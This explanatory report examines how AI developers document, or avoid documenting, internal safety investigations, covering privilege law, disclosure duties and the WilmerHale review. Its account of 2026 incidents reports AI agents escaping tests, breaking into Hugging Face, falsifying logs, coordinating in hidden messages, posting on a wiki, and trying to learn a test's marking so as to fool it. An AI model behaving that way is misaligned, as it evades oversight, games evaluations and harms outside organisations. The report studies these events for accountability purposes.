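# Written records of AI companies' internal safety investigations, and decisions kept out of writing

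## What is an internal safety investigation, and what counts as a record of it?

An internal safety investigation is an inquiry that a company runs or commissions into its own safety failure, near miss or safety-related conduct. The investigation is internal if the company's staff, its board or a board committee leads it, rather than a regulator or prosecutor, according to a chapter on accounting fraud published by O'Reilly. Outside lawyers and forensic accountants can do much of the work in an investigation that is still internal.

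Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now investigate events with few precedents. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI investigated and released its findings that August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Many internal investigations end without a published account, and some are never written up.

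### Reviews, investigations and inquiries

A safety review is an assessment a company makes before it trains, uses or releases a model, and before anything has gone wrong. The company's staff usually carry it out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is a typical scheme. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model looks dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report follows, listing the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads these reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. The scheme may change soon because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

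Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work in much the same way. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board learns of the decision afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, in which case the board must also approve the report.

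Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, so waiting until release to ask whether a model is safe is late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a written argument for safety whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use.

Engineers and security staff usually run the investigation after an incident, to find out what happened, how far it spread and why. Events outside the company can also prompt an investigation. *Internal investigations*, a LexisNexis guide for lawyers, lists press reports and customers' allegations among the triggers. After its competitor OpenAI disclosed a problem, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own model evaluations. Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another firm's test environment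 and got into the live systems of real organisations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode.

An inquiry into leaders' conduct might examine whether they misled the board or overrode a warning. Staff cannot credibly investigate their own bosses. When allegations implicate senior management, the board typically sets up a special committee of independent directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource* (2017). Sometimes the whole board takes charge. One director quoted in Tapestry Networks' *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2024) said this happened in one case because "no one wanted to defer to others".

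Either way, the directors commonly hire a law firm. OpenAI's board hired WilmerHale in December 2023, after the previous board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, and Altman had returned within days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) noted that a key question was whether the firm would produce a written report. The review ended in oral briefings. Whether such an inquiry concerns safety depends on what the leaders are supposed to have hidden or overruled.

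One kind of investigation can turn into another. If an incident investigation finds that a manager ignored a warning, it may have to become an inquiry into that manager, with different people in charge. Investigations can also inform later risk assessments, though this is hard if nobody wrote them up. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws, includes past incident investigations among the sources for these assessments.

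### What a record is, and what it is for

*Information and documentation* (2016), ISO's international standard on records management, defines a record broadly as information that an organisation creates or receives, and then maintains as evidence and as an asset, because the law requires it or in the course of business. A record can take any form, including a chat message, a spreadsheet or a machine-generated log. So that later readers can trust a record, ISO says it should be made at the time of the event or soon afterwards, by someone with direct knowledge of the facts or by a system routinely used for the task.

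Relying on a system to log its own activity is riskier in AI than in most fields because AI agents can falsify their logs, as agents did during the OpenAI incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the log to come from the system that monitors an agent, never from the agent itself.

Logs show what a model did, but a company also needs a decision record to show what people concluded and chose. This is a document written at the time that states the decision, who made it, the evidence they relied on and any objections they overruled. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also include whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

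Records serve three purposes, one of which is learning. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody there understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Nobody can know whether fuller notes in May would have helped them understand it sooner, but written notes at least let a second person connect one oddity with another.

Another purpose of a record is to make someone answer for a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a record provides "answerability, not accountability, on its own". It lets others demand an explanation from the person it names, but that person is accountable only if a bad explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty.

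The last is proof, which can help the company as well as its critics. ISO lists support in litigation among the benefits of good records. A reasonable decision that turned out badly is much easier to defend if the reasoning was written down. The same record may also prove that the company received a warning and that someone disregarded it.

### An invented case

Suppose that a frontier developer called Calder is testing an unreleased model. Calder and everything that happens there are invented.

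**Noticing.** An engineer at Calder reads the results of an overnight test in which the model had to repair a faulty program inside a sealed environment with no route to the internet. The model repaired the program, but the list of network requests includes one to an outside address, which replied. The test software logged this automatically, and Calder's systems will delete the log after thirty days unless someone intervenes. The engineer might file a ticket, post in the team chat or tell a colleague in person. Only the log is certain to exist, and it doesn't include the engineer's interpretation of the request.

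**Triage.** The safety lead on duty decides whether this is an incident and how serious it is. Calder's form has a box for severity but none for reasons. The lead picks "low", types "configuration error" and closes the ticket. If the engineer only mentioned the matter aloud, there may be no ticket. A near miss dismissed at this stage never reaches the later ones. OpenAI's public description of its triage covers how staff judge severity and whom they notify, but doesn't mention written reasons for ruling an event out.

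**Investigation.** Two weeks later, another engineer spots the same address in a different test. The lead reopens the question, and four people spend several days pulling logs, repeating tests and talking to whoever built the environment. They find that the model discovered a misconfigured server and used it to reach the internet eleven times, including during tests that counted towards its safety review. By now the team has working notes, a rough timeline and a long chat thread. It might write a report on the cause and the lessons, or it might fix the server and go back to work without writing one.

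Company policies differ on whether an investigation must be documented. OpenAI says that after an investigation it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to document what it learned, which leaves the write-up optional. Anthropic's commitment is firmer but narrower. It promises to investigate when staff report a possible breach of its scaling policy, and to document both the report and the findings.

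**Decision.** Calder plans to release the model in nine days. The chief executive, the head of research and the safety lead meet for forty minutes. The safety lead wants to delay the release to repeat every test in which the model might have looked up the answers. The head of research thinks that fixing the server is enough, and the chief executive agrees. A decision record would include the safety lead's objection and the reason for overruling it. Without one, the only remaining evidence of the decision is a calendar entry for the meeting and the fact that the model was released on schedule.

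A record written a month later, after trouble has started, is a poor substitute for one made at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that an objection logged after the fact shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed anything. OpenAI promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A rule like that would cover Calder's meeting if Calder treated it as part of the safety review, but not if everyone present thought of it as a chat about a server.

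**Report to the board.** Calder's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, has meanwhile asked an outside law firm to investigate the affair. A firm can report its findings to directors in writing, orally or both, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Anatomy of Director Led Investigations*. Willkie, another law firm, prefers oral interim reports but grants that a written report offers much more content and more precise analysis. Some investigations end with an oral presentation because a written report might later reach an opponent in court, and the minutes then typically note that the lawyers delivered legal advice, according to Peters Brovner's *Reporting the Results of an Internal Corporate Investigation*. Calder's directors hear an oral report for twenty-five minutes and ask questions, but a director who joins the following year will find only one line about it in the minutes.

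### Privilege, work product and discovery

The lawyers' caution at that last stage rests on three legal ideas, given here in their US form.

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. These include emails and chat messages as well as formal reports. Each side can also question witnesses under oath.

Privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so Calder's engineer would still have to answer a question about the server. A lawyer who advises boards told Bloomberg Law that boards favour law firms for internal investigations because privilege protects the problems the firms identify. LexisNexis cautions that written communications among staff about an investigation may not be privileged.

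Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can usually obtain it only by showing a substantial need for the facts in it and no reasonable way to get them elsewhere. The lawyers' opinions have even stronger protection. A report that Calder's engineers would have written anyway to fix the server has a weak claim to being work product.

### Four duties

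A law can impose four different duties on a company in Calder's position, and people often run them together under the name of record-keeping.

| Duty | What it demands | Calder's position if nobody wrote up the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| To create | Write something down in the first place | In breach |
| To keep | Preserve a record that exists, usually for a set number of years | Must preserve any logs and messages the duty covers; has no report to preserve |
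| To hand over | Give a record to a regulator, court or other party | Hands over the same logs and messages |
| To publish | Make a record, or a summary of it, available to everyone | Has no findings on paper to publish |

The last three apply only where a record exists. A company that investigates and decides entirely in conversation can comply with all three, fully and honestly, without leaving a written record.

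In cases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to the files of federal agencies, US courts have distinguished a duty to hand over records from a duty to create or keep them. In a decision published on FindLaw, an appeals court ruled for the CIA against a group that had requested records, repeating the Supreme Court's 1980 holding that "FOIA imposes no duty on the agency to create records." In *Hardimon v. United States*, available on CounselStack, the court received a sworn statement that a guard kept no visitor log or sign-in sheet. It cited the settled rule that a requester is entitled only to what an agency has "chosen to create and retain".

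FOIA applies to agencies, not companies, but a demand for a company's documents can also reach only records that already exist. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details of the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had already investigated at length and in writing, so there was a lot of written material to request. If it had done the same work by word of mouth, a demand for documents would have produced machine logs and scattered messages but no findings.

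A software company can hardly avoid keeping some written records, because its machines log almost everything. The records most likely to be missing are therefore those of human judgement, such as why the safety lead chose "low" or why the chief executive overruled the objection. A law that requires a company to file or publish a report on a stated subject also requires it to create that report, but no other record. Calder could write its filing from memory on the day of the deadline and keep no record of the reasoning behind it.

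### Two kinds of public record

"Public record" has two meanings. The first is an account that a company publishes, by choice or obligation, such as OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident. The company writes the account and largely decides what to include. Forlini's article on OpenAI's report promised readers both the main takeaways and what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

The second is a document that a public body holds and that anyone may request. In the United States, the Department of Justice describes FOIA as a scheme for requesting "agency records". *Records Subject to FOIA*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that these can be in any format but must already exist. Calder is a private company, so FOIA does not cover its tickets and minutes. If it files an incident report with a federal agency, the agency's copy may become a record that a journalist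 can request, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets, or the law that required the filing keeps it confidential.

A published account and a record held by a public body can each exist without the other. Calder might publish a long, readable account of the affair while no public body holds any documents about it. Or a regulator might have a full report in its files that Calder never published and that nobody outside knows to request.

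## What have AI companies put in writing when they investigated themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both investigated themselves in public view, and the documents they released range from an 800-word press release to a 37-page technical report. How much outsiders could check depended more on who else had the evidence than on the length of the document.

### The review of Sam Altman's dismissal

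When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the new board promised an independent review of the events around his dismissal. The directors who had dismissed him had demanded one as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. Farrow discussed their findings in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (2026).

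Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the board's three members at the time, formed the committee that oversaw the review. In December 2023 OpenAI announced that the committee had interviewed several law firms and picked two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin. Farrow describes Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman helped install. That is a good reason to want to see how they reached their conclusions, though it doesn't show that the conclusions were wrong.

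OpenAI published the outcome of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. The law firm's mandate was to review the events of 17 November 2023, when the old board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and his co-founder Greg Brockman as directors. The lawyers also looked at management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and at others they found themselves. They interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

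About half of OpenAI's press release on the WilmerHale review introduces three new directors and lists governance changes. The findings take up a little over 200 words. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. It also found that the board had stated its reasons accurately in public and had not expected to destabilise the company. The board had moved fast, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

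Readers can't tell from the summary what the conduct was. WilmerHale confirmed that the old board had acted over a lack of candour, as the board said at the time, but this leaves open whether the board was right. On the day of the announcement, Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

OODA Loop (2024) said that WilmerHale had submitted its report and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. Two years later, though, Farrow said that the firm had given its conclusions only in oral briefings and that nothing emerged apart from the press release. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages.

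Farrow's account is probably right. He and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people over eighteen months, and OpenAI's own wording fits what they found. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and did not mention a report. It did refer to "the record developed by WilmerHale", so the review must have left some material, such as the documents the lawyers collected and perhaps notes of their interviews. But it seems nobody ever wrote an account of the review's overall findings.

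However, Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, had set out the accusations against Altman in memos. Copies have circulated in Silicon Valley, and anyone who has one can read the accusations but not the lawyers' assessment of them.

The committee arguably didn't need a formal report. Its job was to advise a very small board on whether to keep a chief executive. Its members made up most of that board and could question the lawyers directly as often as they liked, so a long document might have added little to their understanding.

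That argument gets weaker once the board changes, and OpenAI's board changed the day it announced the result. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the briefing. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received it. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow also thinks the statement was untrue, but says Altman may have been misinformed. Some board members have since complained that they should have had the briefing.

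After an oral briefing, even the people in charge of the company can disagree about who knows the findings. If a later director asks for them, someone has to reconstruct from memory what the lawyers said in early 2024. If there were a written report, anyone with access to the new directors' papers could check whether it was included.

### A disputed vote

Farrow also described a board vote on converting OpenAI from a non-profit to a for-profit. One director apparently wanted to vote against it, and a lawyer at the meeting warned that a "no" might attract too much scrutiny. The vote was recorded as an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account, and Farrow presents the facts as unresolved.

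If Farrow's sources are right, this case differs from the WilmerHale review because a record exists but is wrong. Someone reading it years later would conclude that no director had opposed the conversion. An abstention gives a reader less reason to ask questions than a "no" would, because it can mean a conflict of interest, a lack of information or indecision.

If OpenAI is right, the record is accurate and either the director or the source misremembered. Outsiders can't tell which version is correct. The dispute would have been much less likely if the decision record had included the director's objection in the director's own words, because a single word such as "abstained" is easy to record wrongly and hard to contest later.

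### Was the WilmerHale review about safety?

According to OpenAI's summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. If that is accurate, the review was an inquiry into governance. WilmerHale's mandate also suggests this, since it covered the dismissal and management but not whether any model was dangerous or whether anyone had skipped a test.

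But the sentence in the summary is a finding about the old board's motives, not about whether Altman's conduct affected safety. OpenAI's board existed to put a non-profit's mission ahead of growth, and a board that oversees safety depends on what its chief executive tells it. If a chief executive misleads the directors about anything important, they have reason to doubt what they hear about safety too. They might reasonably dismiss the chief executive for lost trust without having a particular unsafe product in mind.

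Some people at OpenAI did complain about safety. According to Farrow, Jan Leike, who led the company's research on controlling much more capable AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was going off the rails on its safety mission. In its summary, OpenAI does not say whether WilmerHale considered such complaints.

The review was about safety only if the disputed candour was partly about safety, and the summary omits that information. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI hid a safety finding, because there may not have been one. It is better evidence of how OpenAI investigated itself. In response to the most serious leadership crisis in its history, the company ran a large investigation and released its conclusions with almost no supporting facts.

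### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' live systems. This time both companies wrote a great deal about the incidents. The table lists the main steps in the written record, drawn from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents, and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What entered the record, or failed to |
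|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into outside systems during a test. Anthropic does not notice. |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems. |
| 19–21 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. It traces the break-in to its own agents and says so publicly. |
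| 29–30 July | Hugging Face publishes its analysis. Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own. |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. Two outside research groups publish another. |
| 4 September | Outside researchers reveal that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a German wiki. |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents and sets itself deadlines for future ones. |

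OpenAI explains the gap between May and July by saying that one team had the information and the leaders responding to the July outage did not appreciate it. They blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. In doing so, they deleted the agents' messages, apparently without knowing how important those were. OpenAI is still reviewing the working practices behind this. It concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

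Anthropic's record was also incomplete. The company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to scan 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The January incident was in that set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Having a Claude model do the reviewing is a little uncomfortable, but it caught all four known cases, which is some evidence that it would have caught others like them.

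Anthropic also publicly revised its explanation. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

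Because the July explanation was written down, readers can compare it with the September one and see what changed and why. If WilmerHale or anyone at OpenAI has reconsidered part of the 2024 review, outsiders have no earlier text to compare with the new view.

### Who wrote the accounts, and what could others check?

OpenAI wrote its own 37-page report. OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of events. Forlini found the report less technical than Hugging Face's analysis, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's report had a technical timeline but no code. It also left out the instructions researchers had given the agents, which would be a natural place to start for a reader who wants to know why the agents behaved badly.

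METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, wrote a separate 91-page report at OpenAI's request. OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, so they could add their own findings to the company's account. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which some 700 later took part in the attack. They also concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a test was marked, so that they could fool the marking. The usual press explanation was that the agents were stealing the test's answers, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce those by then.

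However, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of the attack, but not the late-May observations, the security response of 5 July, the alert of 19 July or OpenAI's decisions after that alert. The investigators could study in detail what the agents did and why, but their remit mostly excluded what OpenAI's staff knew, whom they told and why they let testing resume. The public depends on OpenAI's account for those answers.

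Because of the dates chosen, nobody outside the company examined the period when people made mistakes. The limit may have had an innocent reason, since METR and Redwood were investigating the models' behaviour, and a week of transcripts from 1,200 agents is already a lot to read.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. It lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic also published the complete transcript of the incident that worried it most, so that others could test its interpretation. The terms look good, but their value will depend on what METR finds and whether it can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

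### An incident that outsiders wrote up first

Neither company's reports in July and August mentioned the wiki. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

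After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when it arrived. The Commission therefore had a written account that the public hadn't seen and, as far as anyone knows, the two members of Congress hadn't either.

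OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI field had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the company had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines, but accepted OpenAI's point. The code's deadlines apply to events such as serious security breaches and serious harm to health or property, and thousands of odd posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly fit any of the categories.

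The researchers succeeded because a wiki keeps a history of every edit and OpenAI did not run this one. If the agents had left the same messages on one of OpenAI's internal systems, outsiders would have had to wait for the company to mention them.

### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

Eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In these, models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet or communicated between training environments that should have been separate. The earliest dated from the previous October, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, so the public learned of it roughly eleven months later.

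OpenAI announced a new procedure at the same time. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will report it publicly within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI will report it within twelve business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, disclosure will take longer. This track is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties.

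OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating an incident, and it says it will lean towards transparency when it is unsure how significant the incident is. It can also delay publishing details for security or legal reasons. An employee who wants an incident disclosed and is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

This procedure is an improvement on having none. Six business days is fast, and giving every employee the right to flag a case reduces the chance that one manager suppresses it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

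The third track is the weak point because it has no firm deadline, yet it is likely to cover the incidents outsiders would most want to hear about. Both the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki episode involved third parties. There are fair reasons not to set a firm deadline, since the third party may need time to repair its systems and a hasty account can be wrong, as Anthropic found. But OpenAI's staff decide which track a case belongs on, and an employee who disagrees can only appeal to more senior people at OpenAI.

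The deadlines also apply only to incidents that OpenAI has decided to disclose. If the teams conclude that a case isn't worth reporting, the procedure, as Fried and Sabin describe it, does not require them to publish that decision or their reasons. A list of rejected cases, even one that only an outside reviewer could read, would make it possible to judge later whether OpenAI's decisions were sensible.

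### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

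The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI appears to have released no written findings from the investigation. The public has very little evidence for checking either the company's conclusion or the researchers' denial. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. But it isn't clear which rule OpenAI thinks the researchers broke, or whether its objection concerned what they told METR, how they sent it, or whether they had permission.

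Employers often have good reasons not to publish findings about individual staff. A report might contain private information or repeat accusations that turn out to be false. It might also reveal the information the company was trying to protect. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to post such a report on its website.

OpenAI has other options, though. It could give the researchers a written statement of the rule they broke and the messages that broke it. They could then answer specific charges, and would be free to publish the statement if they thought it unfair. OpenAI could also ask someone independent to judge whether the findings support the dismissals. METR would be a poor choice because it is part of the dispute, but a retired judge would be suitable, as would an outside lawyer who does no other work for OpenAI.

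The case matters beyond the three people involved because outside evaluators rely on staff who are willing to talk to them. If employees can't tell which conversations are safe, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator's report will be worse without anyone knowing what is missing. The term in Anthropic's agreement that lets staff share confidential information with METR is useful because it gives employees written permission before the conversation.

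### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must write about risk in the regular reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can face legal liability if those reports are misleading. So one might expect AI incidents to appear there even when a company publishes nothing else about them.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how specifically companies mention AI incidents in their own reports. They took the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mostly from media reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies, and Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the matched incidents. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months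 for the most specific mention.

Companies identified only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings. For another 3, they reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident behind it. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing relevant.

The language in the filings was often very general. A filing counted as related if it mentioned either the type of technology or the type of harm involved, and only 84 of the 278 mentioned both. For example, if a company's chatbot had harmed a teenager, a paragraph in its filing about chatbots giving inaccurate answers would have counted as related.

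Most of the incidents that appeared in filings had cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported a loss of about $478 million connected with Cruise, its driverless-car business. The researchers found no sign that more harmful incidents were more likely to appear in filings, but with only seven cases they could easily have missed a real difference.

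To check whether they had overlooked any disclosures, the researchers chose 40 of the incidents for which they had found no specific disclosure and read all the relevant filings in full. They found none that they had missed. Changing the time window or leaving out the largest companies made little difference to the overall result.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that used a different method, also found that companies rarely identify their own failures. It examined 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after the event, and checked whether the company had ever mentioned that type of risk, which is a much easier test than identifying the incident. In half of the cases it had not. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The two studies share some incidents, so they are not fully independent.

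Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. Their explanation is that a system failure tends to cost the company money, while harm to society mostly falls on other people.

The law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important. A serious safety incident at a very large company may not change the value of its shares, and leaving it out can then be legal. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they did not find that any company had broken the law.

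Both studies rely on databases of incidents that became public in some other way, so they miss any event that a company noticed, investigated and kept to itself. Chincholikar and Chawla also had to leave out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that didn't disclose an incident may still have investigated it, since it might have a thorough report in its files and see no reason to mention it to investors. Still, the studies show that these filings are a poor substitute for a record of safety incidents, even though they are compulsory and carry legal liability.

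### No record, and a record that one company controls

The events of 2026 suggest that a company-written report is useful even though the company can leave out whatever it likes. OpenAI's August report gave dates that people could compare with Hugging Face's. In it, OpenAI also admitted that a team had noticed something in May, which gave everyone else an obvious question to ask. Even a selective account commits the company to particular claims, some of which may later prove false or incomplete. The 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review contained very few such claims.

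An AI company decides which claims to make and when. Most of the important corrections in 2026 came from evidence that the company did not control or had agreed to share. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents only after Hugging Face had announced it. A website's edit history revealed the wiki episode. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing files for someone else to read. METR and Redwood could correct the common explanation of the attack because they had the transcripts.

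None of this would have helped with the WilmerHale review, because no other organisation had a copy of the findings and no server had logged them.

Outsiders also have trouble learning how people handled the 2026 incidents. METR and Redwood have analysed the messages that AI agents sent one another in July, but OpenAI has yet to explain what its engineers told one another in May or whether anybody wrote it down.

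## Why do companies keep findings out of writing?

Companies avoid putting findings in writing mainly because they fear that an opponent in a lawsuit will obtain them. US law protects much of what a company and its lawyers tell each other, and often their paperwork too. But the protection depends on why the company commissioned the work and who later hears about it. A company may not know whether a report will stay private until a judge rules on it, perhaps years later.

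### How a lawyer-led investigation becomes privileged

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, investigated with outside lawyers. They sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, then interviewed those managers and about 33 other employees. Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments, and the tax authorities then demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes.

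An appeals court had ruled that privilege covered only what the most senior people told the lawyers, because only they could act on the advice. It worried that a broader rule would create a "zone of silence" around the company. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often know things the lawyers need to hear. It held that the employees' answers were privileged because their superiors had told them to speak to the lawyers so that the company could get legal advice, and everyone had kept the answers confidential.

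Privilege doesn't cover facts, so the tax authorities could still ask an employee about the payments, though they couldn't read what that employee had told Thomas. They had already interviewed about 25 people from a list Upjohn gave them. The Court reasoned that privilege left the authorities "in no worse position than if the communications had never taken place".

This reasoning works better for bribes than for safety failures. An investigator who suspects a bribe knows roughly what to ask. Someone suing Calder, the invented AI developer whose model reached the internet during tests, could question the engineers and demand the server logs. But the most useful result of Calder's investigation would be a conclusion, such as that the safety lead dismissed the first alert because the form didn't require reasons. There might be no single witness who knows that, and the plaintiff would have to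 work it out again from the same scattered evidence, possibly years later.

The rule that privilege doesn't extend to facts doesn't give opponents access to lawyers' notes, either. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who sued over her employer's treatment of her hearing disability. She cited *Upjohn* for that rule when she asked for the notes of the county's lawyer, who had investigated her complaint, but the argument failed.

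In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court also protected the lawyers' notes as work product, quoting its 1947 warning that if opponents could read lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The judges therefore intended the protection partly to encourage lawyers to write things down. A company that has this protection and still asks for an oral briefing is being more cautious than the judges expected.

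*In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) broadened the protection, at least in federal courts in Washington, D.C. KBR, the government contractor in the case, had investigated alleged fraud on its contracts. Its law department oversaw the investigation, but non-lawyers did some of the work. Harry Barko, a whistleblower, sued KBR and asked for the files. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that regulations required the investigation, so KBR would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice.

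The appeals court reversed that order. It held that an investigation is privileged if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege* called this a major victory for corporate lawyers. In-house lawyers can run the investigation and have other staff do the interviews. According to Midpage's *In Re: Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.*, the court also held that nobody has to use particular words to tell employees that the interviews are for legal advice.

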